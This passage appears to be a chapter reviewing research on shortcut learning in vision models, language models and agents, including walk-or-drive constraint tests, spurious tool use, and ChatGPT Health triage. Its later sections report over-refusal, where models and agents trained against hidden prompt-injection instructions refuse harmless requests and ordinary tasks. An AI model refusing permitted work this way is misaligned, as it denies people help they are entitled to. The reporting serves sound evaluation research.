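Waterbirds fixes the match rate at 95%. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) varies both this rate and the stage of training at which the cue is reliable. The paper defines "cue precision" as the probability *p* that an object's texture is the one assigned to its class. With ten classes, the texture gives no information about the class at *p* = 0.10 and identifies it perfectly at *p* = 1.

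The idea came from hypotheses about people who are blind from birth or early childhood. Park and colleagues wanted to know whether poor visual input early in training protects a network from shortcuts, or whether the protection comes from simple cues being unreliable at that stage. They did not try to model blindness.

The first experiment used artificial pictures of four shapes in four textures, where shape was the right answer. In the condition with the strongest shortcut, a small convolutional network scored 89.4% on pictures like those in training. On conflict cases, where texture and shape pointed to different answers, it scored 5.6% and followed the texture 87.9% of the time. Another copy, trained first on random textures, scored almost the same on the ordinary pictures (87.7%) but got 81.2% of the conflict cases right.

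For a more realistic test, they used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as ships and dogs, and laid a texture for each class over the pictures. In one version, they kept seven sets of image features fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top. One set was just the raw pixels, and the others came from pretrained networks, including DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, both trained on very large image collections. The averages were:

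| Texture matches label in training | Accuracy on data like the training data | Accuracy on conflict cases | Follows the texture on conflict cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57.9% | 56.9% | 4.9% |
| 25% | 72.0% | 55.2% | 9.9% |
| 50% | 84.0% | 50.8% | 18.3% |
| 75% | 91.3% | 44.9% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 100.0% | 11.4% | 85.5% |
| 100%, degraded pictures | 83.6% | 5.6% | 77.3% |

In the first five rows, the ordinary score rises at every step while the score on conflict cases falls. The conflict score drops 12 points as the match rate rises from 10% to 75%, and another 33.5 points as it rises from 75% to 100%. Similarly, the two-weight model kept its shortcut permanently only when no training example contradicted it.

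The last row shows that degrading the pictures gave no protection as long as the texture still predicted the label. If anything, it made things worse, perhaps because it obscured the objects more than the texture. When Park and colleagues removed the texture at test time, the classifier trained on degraded pictures recognised only 12.9% of the objects, compared with 65.9% for the one trained at a 10% match rate.

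Park and colleagues compared classifiers with nearly equal ordinary scores to test whether those in the upper rows avoided the shortcut only because they had learned less of everything. On the features of one vision transformer, a classifier trained at a 50% match rate had an ordinary score of 89.4% and scored 72.5% on conflict cases. A classifier trained on degraded pictures with a perfect cue had an ordinary score of 89.1% but scored only 3.7% on conflict cases.

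Stronger overlays also lowered accuracy on conflict cases. With a perfect match rate, accuracy fell from 28.2% under the faintest overlay to 7.8% under the strongest. With a 10% match rate, which made the cue uninformative, it fell from 70.4% to 52.0%. Accuracy was therefore lower with the faintest perfect cue than with the strongest uninformative one. In the terms of Hermann and colleagues, accuracy depended on both the texture's predictivity, which the match rate changes, and its availability, which the overlay strength changes.

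These results provide limited evidence about pretraining. The features differed between rows of the table only where the pictures changed, so the drop from 56.9% to 11.4% happened in the classifier on top. Good pretrained features did not stop that classifier from relying on a perfect cue. As with Waterbirds, the classifier didn't use the available information about the object.

### How quickly later training undoes the benefit

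Park and colleagues also trained two networks from scratch on the CIFAR-10 pictures, this time in two stages. The match rate varied in the first stage. In the second, the texture was highly predictive for every network, as a cue might be when a developer adapts a carefully trained model to their own data.

After the first stage, the networks trained at a 10% match rate got 30.5% of the conflict cases right and followed the texture in 6.8%. After one pass through the second-stage data, they got 4.7% right and followed the texture in 82.7%. After 48 passes, the networks followed the texture every time, whatever their early training had been.

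This collapse is limited evidence, because the networks had reached only 30.5%, where guessing would give 10%, and the averages cover just two networks with three random starts each. In a similar experiment on handwritten digits, the benefit of early training lasted better. After one pass through texture-rich data, a small convolutional network that had started at a 25% match rate still got 63.3% of the conflict cases right, compared with 3.2% for one that had started with a perfect cue. How fast the benefit disappears therefore depends on the task. But the CIFAR-10 result shows that a network that has learned to ignore a cue can start relying on it again, so a developer who adapts a model to new data has to retest it for shortcuts.

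The networks trained from scratch also needed far more contrary examples than the classifiers in the table. At a 75% match rate, they got only 8.8% of the conflict cases right after the first stage, compared with 44.9% for classifiers on fixed features. This is probably because a new network has to learn to recognise ships and dogs, which takes longer than learning ten textures, whereas most of the fixed features already contained that information. Consistent with this, Park and colleagues found in their digit experiments that making the texture unreliable helped most when a simple classifier could easily read the digit's shape from the features.

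### Whether some architectures are safer

The type of network most prone to shortcuts varies across these experiments. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) planted artificial shortcuts in four standard image collections and found that vision transformers relied on them most and convolutional networks least. Park and colleagues' digit experiment found the reverse order. With a perfect early cue, the small convolutional network's accuracy fell to 3.2% on conflict cases, while a small network built on attention, the mechanism that transformers use, kept 48.0%. On the artificial shapes, both networks did about equally badly under normal training.

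The two studies used different networks, cues and training settings. The settings can matter, since the 2025 study also found that higher learning rates increased reliance on the shortcut. For now, the choice of architecture looks like a poor safeguard against shortcut learning.

Both studies used artificial cues. Park and colleagues say they make no claim about shortcuts that occur naturally in CIFAR-10, and the 2025 study leaves natural shortcuts to future work. HANS is better evidence about natural shortcuts, since word overlap was already in the training data. But one well-known case doesn't show how common such cues are.

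### More than 200 networks and the shape of a cat

Experiments can also get closer to real conditions by leaving the training alone and altering only the test pictures. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues did this in a September 2026 study in iScience. They compared people with more than 200 image networks of many designs, using 240 altered pictures from 48 everyday categories.

The news report *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* describes some of the pictures as plain black silhouettes. Others showed a texture such as fur with no outline, or many small copies of an object packed together, which kept its details but not its overall shape. No network matched the human pattern of successes and failures across all these conditions. The networks did worse than people whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone.

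A follow-up experiment put shape and local detail in conflict. The researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with many small crosses. People still easily named the cat or the butterfly. Most networks failed, labelling the pictures as crosswords, window screens or chain mail, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Studie* (2026).

The two experiments reveal different faults. The silhouettes lack the texture that the networks rely on, while the crosses add a misleading texture that the networks weight too heavily, as with the cat in elephant skin. "Chain mail" is arguably a reasonable label for a picture full of small crosses, and it is wrong only because people who are asked what the picture shows say it is a cat.

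The study also does not show how the networks came to rely on local detail, because they had learned from different data by different methods, and nobody had controlled how well texture predicted the label. The experiment establishes that the crosses changed the networks' answers. Evidence that predictive textures in training produce this kind of reliance comes from experiments like those of Park and colleagues.

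*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) reports a similar comparison. The researchers gave objects the texture of something else and showed only their outer contour. Five leading networks classified 35% of the pictures correctly by shape and 27% by texture. People told to go by shape classified 87% correctly.

The instruction makes the comparison uneven, because the networks weren't told which cue to use. Even so, their answers matched the shape or the texture only about 61% of the time, well below the rate at which people matched the shape alone. Calling these networks "texture-biased" would describe only part of the problem, since they often failed to recognise the altered objects by either cue.

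### Whether scale removes the effect

In the iScience study, newer networks trained on pictures together with text had success rates much closer to those of people than ordinary image networks did. They lost this advantage when the researchers disrupted the overall shape or tested it in isolation. ABC Color's *La inteligencia artificial no es tan buena como los humanos para reconocer* (2026) reports He's conclusion that current vision models, despite their enormous training sets, do not fully resemble people.

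A study of broken outlines is somewhat more favourable to scale. Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, tested 50 people and 1,038 networks on fragmented drawings of everyday objects such as bananas and shovels. Ferra.ru's *Учёные объяснили, почему человек лучше ИИ распознаёт объекты по фрагментам*, a news item on what appears to be the same experiment, reports that some drawings showed as little as 35% of the contour, and that most networks made many errors or did little better than guess. The exceptions were networks trained on huge image collections and then adapted to the task, which came close to human accuracy.

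That result depends on the training examples as well as on scale. Adapting a network to fragmented drawings gives it examples in which the usual details are missing, so it has to use what remains of the outline. The language models that improved on HANS also needed training examples that contradicted the cue. To separate the effect of scale from that of the examples, researchers would have to train networks of different sizes on the same data, with the same planted cue and the same number of exceptions. Comparing finished models can't separate them, because the larger models have usually also seen more exceptions.

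## Experiments with language models and agents

Few researchers can add a cue to the pretraining data of a large language model, so most experiments vary the prompt given to a trained model, much as the iScience study altered only the test pictures. One experiment below adds a cue during a later and much smaller stage of training.

### The car wash at different distances

When the company Opper AI put the car-wash question to 53 models, only five answered correctly every time. Li and colleagues then measured how strongly models favour the answer "walk" and how the distance to the car wash affects this.

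They used seven *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, because these give the exact probability of every possible next word. After each question they added the word "Final:" and calculated

*s* = log p(WALK) − log p(DRIVE).

A positive score means the model favours walking. With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models had positive scores for all six wordings of the question. Their average scores ranged from 2.2, at which "walk" is nine times as likely as "drive", to 13.8, at which it is about a million times as likely. These six models did little better on questions about filling the tank at a nearby petrol station or replacing a flat tyre at a nearby shop. Across the three scenarios, they favoured the right answer in 9 of 108 cases. The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving in 16 of 18.

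Li and colleagues then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Driving is the right choice at every distance if the car needs washing. For comparison, they asked about going out for coffee, where it makes sense to walk to a nearby shop and drive to a distant one.

If the need to bring the car *governed* the decision, distance would stop mattering as soon as the user mentioned washing the car. The score would be negative at 10 metres and at 100 kilometres, and its graph would be flat. If the need to bring the car only *shifts* the decision, the score at distance *d* is the coffee score plus a roughly fixed amount δ:

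*s*(car wash, *d*) ≈ *s*(coffee, *d*) + δ, where δ is negative.

In that case the answer depends on whether δ outweighs the pull of a short distance.

All seven models behaved more like the second description. At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B's score in favour of walking was 8.4 for coffee and 4.9 for the car wash. Both scores fell as the distance grew, and the model first favoured driving at 5 kilometres for coffee and at 2 kilometres for the car wash. It would therefore tell someone to walk to a car wash a kilometre away. GPT-OSS-120B correctly recommended driving to the car wash at every distance because it hardly favoured walking even for coffee. Its coffee score at 10 metres was only 0.9, so a modest shift was enough to change its recommendation. Its car-wash score still fell with distance, which would not happen if the constraint had determined the answer.

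Li and colleagues call the shift "roughly constant", which overstates how uniform it is. For Qwen3.5-27B and the tyre shop, the constraint lowers the score by 4.1 at 10 metres but by only 0.2 on average, so the curve is flatter than the coffee curve as well as lower at short range. The correlations between the curves are all at least 0.80, but they don't show that the shift is constant, because any two curves that fall with distance will correlate. The main conclusion rests instead on the finding that no model had the flat curve that a governing constraint would produce.

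In ablation tests, hiding or changing the distance in the car-wash question moved every model towards driving. Hiding or changing the goal had smaller effects, not always in the same direction. The size of the difference depended heavily on the replacement text. For Qwen3-4B, changing the distance had twice the effect of changing the goal with one kind of replacement and almost nine times the effect with another.

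A constraint that only shifts the decision can still produce the right answer. In another test, the researchers varied the price at a cheaper shop that could not provide the service the user needed. The curves again had similar shapes, but the shift was so large that five of six models chose correctly at every price. In the car wash problem, the constraint adds too little to outweigh a short distance.

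One limitation is that adding "Final:" right after the question gives a model no room to reason, so the scores measure its immediate inclination. The model might answer better if it could write at length.

### Five hundred everyday questions

To find out how widespread the problem is, Li and colleagues wrote a 500-prompt test and collected free-form answers from 14 models. Each prompt combines a tempting cue, such as a short distance or a low price, with an unstated constraint. In one type, the tools or means can't do the job, as when somebody wants to carry a sofa home on foot. In another, the shop doesn't offer the service. The car wash prompt has what they call a *presence* constraint, where an object has to be at the destination.

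The models averaged 84.2% correct on the 142 basic questions where a constraint applied. They averaged 61.5% on presence constraints and 82% to 93% on the other types. GPT-5.4 got 60.6% of the presence questions right. GPT-OSS-120B, the one model that had favoured driving to the car wash, got 31.7%, which suggests that its earlier success had little to do with noticing where the car was.

Nineteen scenarios came in several versions that varied the strength of the cue but kept the same constraint. Average accuracy rose from 70.0% with a strong cue ("literally 50 meters from my front door") to 84.3% with a weak one ("about 2 miles away"), so the models were responding to the cue.

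The test also included 141 rewritten questions without the constraint. Accuracy on these averaged 73.9%, and 11 of the 14 models did worse on them than on the originals. Some of the correct answers to the originals may therefore have come from a tendency to choose the more cautious option. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the rewrites differed from the originals by ten words on average and the language model that graded the answers could see the constraint. Li and colleagues built a stricter test to address these problems.

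### One hundred minimal pairs

That test, CORE-100, is the set of 100 paired questions mentioned earlier. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" removes the constraint and reverses the sensible choice. Five people judged each version of a pair. A pair was eligible only if at least four of them agreed on the answer to each version and two other checkers agreed that only the intended fact had changed. The test includes 100 of the 141 candidate pairs. In July 2026, ten models answered each question seven times, choosing between two labelled options.

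The table gives results for seven of them. *Over-activation* is the rate of acting on the constraint when it is absent, and selectivity is accuracy minus over-activation.

| | Accuracy when the constraint applies | Over-activation | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 23% | 0.71 |
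| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 24% | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

The models erred in both directions. GPT-5.4 usually acted on the constraint in both versions of 29 pairs and usually ignored it in both versions of 8. For Llama 4 Scout, the figures were 39 and 19. Claude Opus 4.6 made only the first kind of error, in 19 pairs.

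Over-activation was about equally common across constraint types, but most of the misses were on presence questions. The ten models averaged 73% accuracy on presence constraints and at least 92% on every other type. GPT-5.4 was correct in 47% of its presence answers and Llama 4 Scout in 28%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes on them. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, the models correctly chose to drive only 46% of the time on average.

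Li and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with people is somewhat unfair to the models. A pair entered the test only if the raters agreed about it, so the raters were bound to do well. On the other hand, some models may have learned the answer to the viral question itself.

A more serious question is whether over-activation should count as much as a miss. Someone who drives 50 metres to buy a gift card still gets the card, but someone who walks to the car wash can't wash the car. By the threshold calculation given earlier, a system that isn't sure whether the constraint applies should lean towards the option that works either way. That defence requires real doubt, but these pairs state the deciding fact, and nearly all the human raters could tell the two versions apart. A model that chooses the same action in both has not used that fact, even if its error does little harm.

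### Prompts that looked like fixes

Li and colleagues tested whether telling a model to think harder would help. Before collecting the answers, they committed to testing three instructions on each of four models. The instructions were to think step by step, to list the conditions that the goal requires, and to break the goal into steps or resources. After correction for multiple testing, the only reliable gain among the twelve comparisons was a 0.04 increase in DeepSeek R1's selectivity when it was told to break down the goal. Estimated selectivity fell in six of the twelve.

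A fourth instruction, outside the planned set, told the model to imagine that the most prominent object or place in the question was missing. DeepSeek R1's accuracy on the constraint-present questions hardly changed, but its over-activation rose by 31 percentage points and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. A test using only the constraint-present questions would not have revealed this harm.

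The overall result was more encouraging in the looser 500-prompt test, where asking for a list of conditions raised the share of questions that Llama 4 Scout answered correctly all ten times from 51.2% to 57.8%. However, the whole gain came from questions without the constraint. On questions with the constraint, which the instruction was supposed to help with, the share fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

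Language models used as graders can have the same fault as the models they grade. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers to CORE-100. When it was told which constraint each pair was about, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the constraint-absent questions as wrong. When it was given only the question, the correct answer and the response, it agreed with the true result on all 480 responses.

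These results don't rule out prompting as a remedy, because the researchers tried only one wording of each instruction, and asking for step-by-step thinking may add little to a model such as DeepSeek R1 that already reasons at length before it answers. Stating the constraint outright did help the models that tended to miss it. A clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry" raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 points more than an equally long clause about the colour of the couch's cover.

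### Knowing a fact and not using it

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They used a database of word associations to write 500 everyday choices in which the tempting option breaks a practical constraint. Gemini got 3.6% of them wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%. The order differs from CORE-100, where two DeepSeek models had the highest selectivity. The two studies may have used different model versions, and their tests also differ. In the 500-question test, the constraint always rules out the tempting option, so a habitually cautious model would do well.

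The researchers also tested whether models lacked the knowledge needed to answer correctly. Their other questions describe a scientist in terms that fit two people, then add a fact that rules one out. Models often chose the wrong person even when they had correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, depending on the model and its reasoning setting.

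Hu and colleagues explain both kinds of error by how often associations occur in the pretraining text. In their theory, the odds of the shortcut answer against the right one are at least roughly

The expression multiplies two ratios. The first is the frequency of the shortcut association divided by the frequency of the right association. The second is the confidence in the shortcut answer given its association, divided by the confidence in the right answer given its association.

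People write about walking short distances far more often than about having to bring a car to a car wash, so the first ratio is large. The theory also assumes that the second ratio is at least 1.

The explanation is plausible, but the theorem depends heavily on another assumption, that nothing else in the prompt changes the relative weight of the two associations. This is close to assuming that the model will overlook the constraint. The distance experiments suggest that the assumption is too strong for the car wash, since mentioning the wash lowered the walking score in every model, by an average of 2 to 10. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail, for example when the two cues often appeared together in the pretraining data.

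### Agents that search because of a tag

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted a cue during training to find out how a model picks up such a habit, which the evidence above does not show. They used an *agent*, a language model that can call tools, and gave it a web search and a program that runs Python code. They trained it to use these tools through *reinforcement learning*, in which the agent attempts a question, earns a reward if its final answer is right, and becomes more likely to repeat what it did on rewarded attempts.

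The training set had 500 factual questions, which usually call for a search, and 500 maths problems, for which Python is more useful. In each training run, the researchers added one irrelevant tag to all the factual questions and none of the maths problems. The tags included a made-up web-index number, the word "reference" in brackets, and an instruction to put the final answer between two markers.

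They then gave the trained agent maths problems with and without the tag. Searching the web is no help with these problems, so any increase in searches is a cue effect in its purest form:

| Tag used in training | Advanced maths, searches with tag | Without tag | School maths, searches with tag | Without tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index number | 22.6% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
| "Reference" | 9.5% | 1.8% | 21.3% | 1.2% |
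| Answer-format instruction | 23.4% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 0.0% |

Adding a tag at test time raised the search rate by up to 39.2 percentage points in agents that had trained on questions with tags. The rise was at most 1.8 points in agents that had trained on the same questions without tags, so the association between tags and searching came from the training.

An ordinary test could easily miss this. On school maths, the web-index number caused an extra search in about two problems out of five but lowered accuracy only from 84.4% to 83.0%, because the agent could ignore what it found. A reward for correct answers could miss it too, as Chang and Geng's argument implies. The answer-format instruction did more damage, lowering accuracy on school maths from 93.4% to 81.6%.

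### Why only one tool had a shortcut

In the reverse experiment, Yang and colleagues put tags that suggested programming, such as a notebook-cell header, on the maths problems, but the agent did not start running Python on factual questions to any meaningful extent. The training data had the same imbalance as before, but the shortcut formed only for the tool that the agent had learned to use well. Over 30 training steps, the agent's accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to about 75%, while its accuracy on maths stayed between 45% and 50%.

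Another possible explanation was that the programming tags were weaker cues, so the researchers swapped the tags. Search-like tags on maths problems still didn't make the agent run Python on factual questions. Programming tags on factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points, even though the agent had learned to search. A strong shortcut therefore seemed to need both a well-learned tool and a tag whose meaning suited that tool.

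Yang and colleagues' conclusion that more capable agents may be more prone to such shortcuts goes further than the evidence. The experiment compares two tools in one model, and the tools differ in many ways besides how well the agent had learned them. The results also fit a narrower explanation, that training links a tag to whatever behaviour it is changing at the time. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever accompanies a rise in reward, and reward did not rise on the maths problems. If so, an agent that already used a tool well before training might not be at much risk. A useful next test would be to give the agent enough maths training to make real progress.

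The researchers also varied the share of tagged training questions that were factual, using the answer-format instruction. When all were factual, the tag raised searches on advanced maths by 21.7 points. At 90% and 80%, the rise was about 12 points, and at 70% it was zero. With the textured photographs of Park and colleagues, by contrast, reliance on the cue grew steadily with the match rate. The apparent threshold between 70% and 80% could be due to chance, since each setting had only one training run.

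### A reward for necessary calls

Yang and colleagues then changed the reward so that it also covered the decision to call a tool. A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether the agent could have answered the question without each call. The total reward became

reward = 1 if the final answer is right, otherwise 0, minus 0.5 for every unnecessary call.

A correct answer now earned 0.5 instead of 1 with one unnecessary search, and 0 with two. Under this reward, the cue effect on maths problems fell to between 0 and 0.3 points for all three tags, and accuracy did not fall.

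This result is impressive, but the scores reported for agents with the new reward are for maths problems, where the ideal number of searches is zero. An agent that had stopped searching altogether would have scored just as well. To show that the reward made tool use more selective, the researchers would also need to report how often these agents still searched when a question required it. The method also depends on the judge, which could rely on shortcuts of its own.

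The study is small and artificial. It used one model with 7 billion parameters, 1,000 training questions, 30 training steps and one random start per condition. Real training data may rarely contain a tag that goes with one tool 80% of the time. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can produce this kind of shortcut, but it does not show that deployed agents have it.

### Harmless requests with alarming words

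Refusing a request is also an intervention, and an alarming word such as "kill" is an obvious cue for it. Violent requests often contain the word, but so do harmless questions about computers and gardening. *XSTest* (2023) was an early attempt to measure how often models refuse because of such a word alone. It contains 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous and 200 dangerous ones that differ from them as little as possible. For example, it matches a question about killing a Python process (a running computer program) with one about killing a person. The dangerous questions identify models that would answer anything.

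According to the summary in *aiXamine* (2025), some of the harmless questions use a word with two meanings, some apply a violent verb to a harmless target, such as garden weeds, and some put an unsafe phrase in a safe context.

*OR-Bench* (2024) extended the idea with an automated method for producing such questions, and contains about 80,000 of them. It defines *over-refusal* as declining to help when a safe and plausible answer is possible. In one of its examples of a borderline request, a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for.

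To show that a single word can cause a refusal, researchers have to change the word and keep the rest of the request the same. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita did this in *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), using eight open-weight models and harmless OR-Bench requests that the models had refused. Replacing one carefully chosen word with a milder synonym lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word changed the rate by at most 2 points. The chosen word therefore has an effect of its own, but it is probably only part of the explanation, because the models tended to refuse these requests and most of the models must still have refused many of them after the change.

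### How often recent models refuse harmless requests

Recent models do well on XSTest. Six leading models scored between 0.95 and 0.99 out of 1, with GPT-5 at 0.97 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.96, according to results that the Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) collected in November 2025. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page now marks the benchmark as saturated, meaning it no longer separates good models from better ones. The questions have been public since 2023, so some of the improvement may be specific to those questions.

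Companies' own figures are lower still. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* gives a refusal rate of 0.08% on harmless requests for Claude Opus 4.1. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a LessWrong forum commentary, reports a higher rate of 0.23% for the next Opus model, Opus 4.5, compared with 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It quotes Anthropic as saying that the refusals were mainly on chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking.

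Refusal rates can be much higher on a test confined to one sensitive subject. *RefusalBench* (2026) measures how 18 leading models respond to prompts about biological research, from harmless ones to *dual-use* ones, which could serve both research and harm. On its leaderboard, Grok 4.20 refused 3% of the harmless requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro 4%, and Claude Opus 4.5 33%. Claude Opus 4.5's rate was more than 100 times its 0.23% on Anthropic's broader set. Both figures could be correct, because a broad set contains few requests that sound like biological weapons research, while a biologist may make many in a working day.

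A low refusal rate on harmless requests isn't enough by itself either. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused only 17% of the dual-use requests, 13 points more than its rate on harmless ones. The difference was 79 points for Grok 4.20 and 67 for Claude Opus 4.5. This difference has the same form as selectivity, but it compares groups of requests rather than matched pairs. Grok 4.20 had the best score of this kind in the original study but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. It is debatable whether a model *should* refuse dual-use requests, since many come from legitimate researchers. Nine of the 18 models often gave partial help with warnings, which a count of refusals can't capture.

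It is also unclear whether the model itself was refusing. *RefusalBench* reports in its full abstract that 99.8% of the outright refusals through Anthropic's service carried the same reason code, and interprets this to mean that refusals depend more on how users reach the model than on the model's weights. A separate filter in front of the model could produce that pattern. In that case, the biologist would still be refused, but retraining the model would not fix the problem.

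How often a model refuses harmless requests seems almost unrelated to how often it complies with harmful ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models, many of them small and several years old. On OR-Bench, over-refusal ranged from 0.26% to 40.7%, and its correlation with harmful compliance was −0.03. Airavata, an Indian model, had the highest rate of over-refusal and still complied with 11.7% of the harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B was below 1% on both measures. If the models differed only in how cautious they were, those that refused more harmless requests would comply with fewer harmful ones. The lack of this pattern suggests that they also differ in how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

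Al Hasan and Biswas found that the name of a group of people can trigger a refusal, much as an alarming word can. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a message expressing pride in being Jewish, on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory. Its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people.

The latest reports from developers are mixed. In July 2026 Anthropic described Claude Opus 5's over-refusal rate as among the lowest of any recent model. A month earlier, it had reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cybersecurity coding tests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more harmless ones. Part of the safety gain in cybersecurity therefore seems to have come from a general increase in refusals.

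### Agents that reject harmless work

A needless refusal does more harm when the model is an agent carrying out a task. Attackers can hide instructions in the emails, files and web pages that agents read. Developers can train a model to resist such instructions by showing it examples of attacks and of harmless input. Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, measured how three defences of this kind affected performance on harmless tasks in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

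Agents with one defence refused 46% to 47% of 97 ordinary tasks at the first step, while the same models without it refused 0% to 1%. Li and Zhao also tested the models on 61 harmless technical texts that contained security terms, for example in instructions to override a timeout setting. The undefended models rejected none of these texts, while models with either of two defences rejected 25% to 71%. The third defence did not increase refusals or rejections in either test.

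Li and Zhao attribute all the failures to shortcut learning. The rejected texts fit that explanation well, because words like "override" are common in both attacks and manuals. The refusals at the first step are harder to explain this way, since they happened before the agents had read any outside material that could contain such words. Training might instead have made these agents generally reluctant to use tools. Testing them on the same tasks with different wording would help distinguish the two explanations.

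## Tests of triage, crisis and handover decisions

A chatbot that tells a seriously ill person to wait can do far more damage than one that refuses a harmless question. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026, and researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it two days later. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported the results that February in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, published in Nature Medicine.

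Mount Sinai's press release, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), reports that the tool has about 40 million daily users. Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026) gives that figure for everyone who asks ChatGPT a health question, which seems more likely because the tool was only weeks old.

### Sixty cases in sixteen variants

The researchers wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and the other with laboratory values, vital signs and examination findings added. They gave the tool each of the resulting 60 *vignettes*, or short case descriptions, in 16 variants, for a total of 960 responses. The variants differed in four factors: the patient's race, the patient's gender, whether a friend or relative had played the symptoms down, and whether there was an obstacle to getting care, such as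 a lack of insurance.

The tool had to answer with one of four letters. A meant staying at home, B seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C seeing one within 24–48 hours, and D going to the emergency department now. Three physicians used clinical guidelines to set the right answers and agreed closely. Half the vignettes were *clear cases* with one right answer. The other half were *edge cases*, for which two neighbouring levels were acceptable. The results for the clear cases were:

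| Right answer | Scenarios | Correct | Too little urgency | Too much urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stay at home | 4 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B: doctor within weeks | 4 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: emergency department now | 2 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

In the mildest cases, where patients could have stayed at home, the tool told 95% to see a doctor when it had no measurements and 34% when it had them. The study's findings on suicide warnings are more directly about irrelevant cues than the 51.6% in the last row, which made the headlines.

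### When the crisis banner appeared

ChatGPT Health can show a "Help is available" banner below its reply that links to the US 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. One scenario in the main test described a patient who was thinking of suicide and had identified a method. The banner appeared in all 16 variants without test results and in none of the 16 with normal results. After a reviewer asked for more cases, the researchers wrote five more scenarios and tested them on 27 January. The table covers all seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts. *Passive* thoughts are wishes to be dead, such as hoping not to wake up, while *active* thoughts are about killing oneself.

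| Scenario | Type of thoughts | Method identified | Banner with test results | Banner without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient with an identified method | Active | Yes | 0 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Sleep-deprived new parent | Active | Yes | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| First suicidal thoughts, under acute stress | Active | Yes | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| After losing a job | Active | No | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
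| After antidepressants failed | Active | No | 16 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Suicidal thoughts with alcohol use | Active | No | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Worsening depression | Passive | No | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

Four of the seven scenarios never triggered the banner, including two in which the patient had identified a method. Adding test results removed the banner completely in the first scenario. In the antidepressant scenario, the results instead raised the banner's rate from 44% to 100%. They also raised it slightly for the patient with worsening depression.

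Adding test results changed the probability of a banner (the cue effect defined earlier) by −1 in the first scenario, +0.56 in the antidepressant scenario and +0.13 in the depression scenario. The average over all seven scenarios is only −0.04, so looking at the average alone would give the impression that test results hardly mattered.

The study's senior author, Girish Nadkarni, says in the Mount Sinai release that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk". The table only weakly supports this. The banner appeared in 17% of responses to patients with an identified method, 24% of responses to those with active thoughts but no method, and 6% of responses to those with passive thoughts. The least severe group had the lowest rate, and the gap between the other two groups comes from one scenario in each.

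The result also depends on how one classifies the antidepressant scenario, which the supplement titles "passive suicidal ideation" but counts as active. Counting it as passive would raise the passive group's rate to 39% and lower the middle group's to zero, which would look much more like an inversion. Ramaswamy and colleagues told the reviewers that they found no systematic relationship between the banner and either severity or test results. It is easier to defend the simpler criticism that 80 of the 96 responses to patients who had identified a method had no banner.

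### Why the table does not identify the cue

Normal blood tests do not show whether a person with suicidal thoughts and a method in mind is in danger. The change from 16 banners to none therefore shows that the system's decision depended on irrelevant context, but not which part of that context mattered. A rule that suppressed the banner whenever a message contained test results would not explain the antidepressant scenario, and a rule that used test results as a trigger would not explain the first one. The effect of whatever the system responded to therefore depended on the rest of the message.

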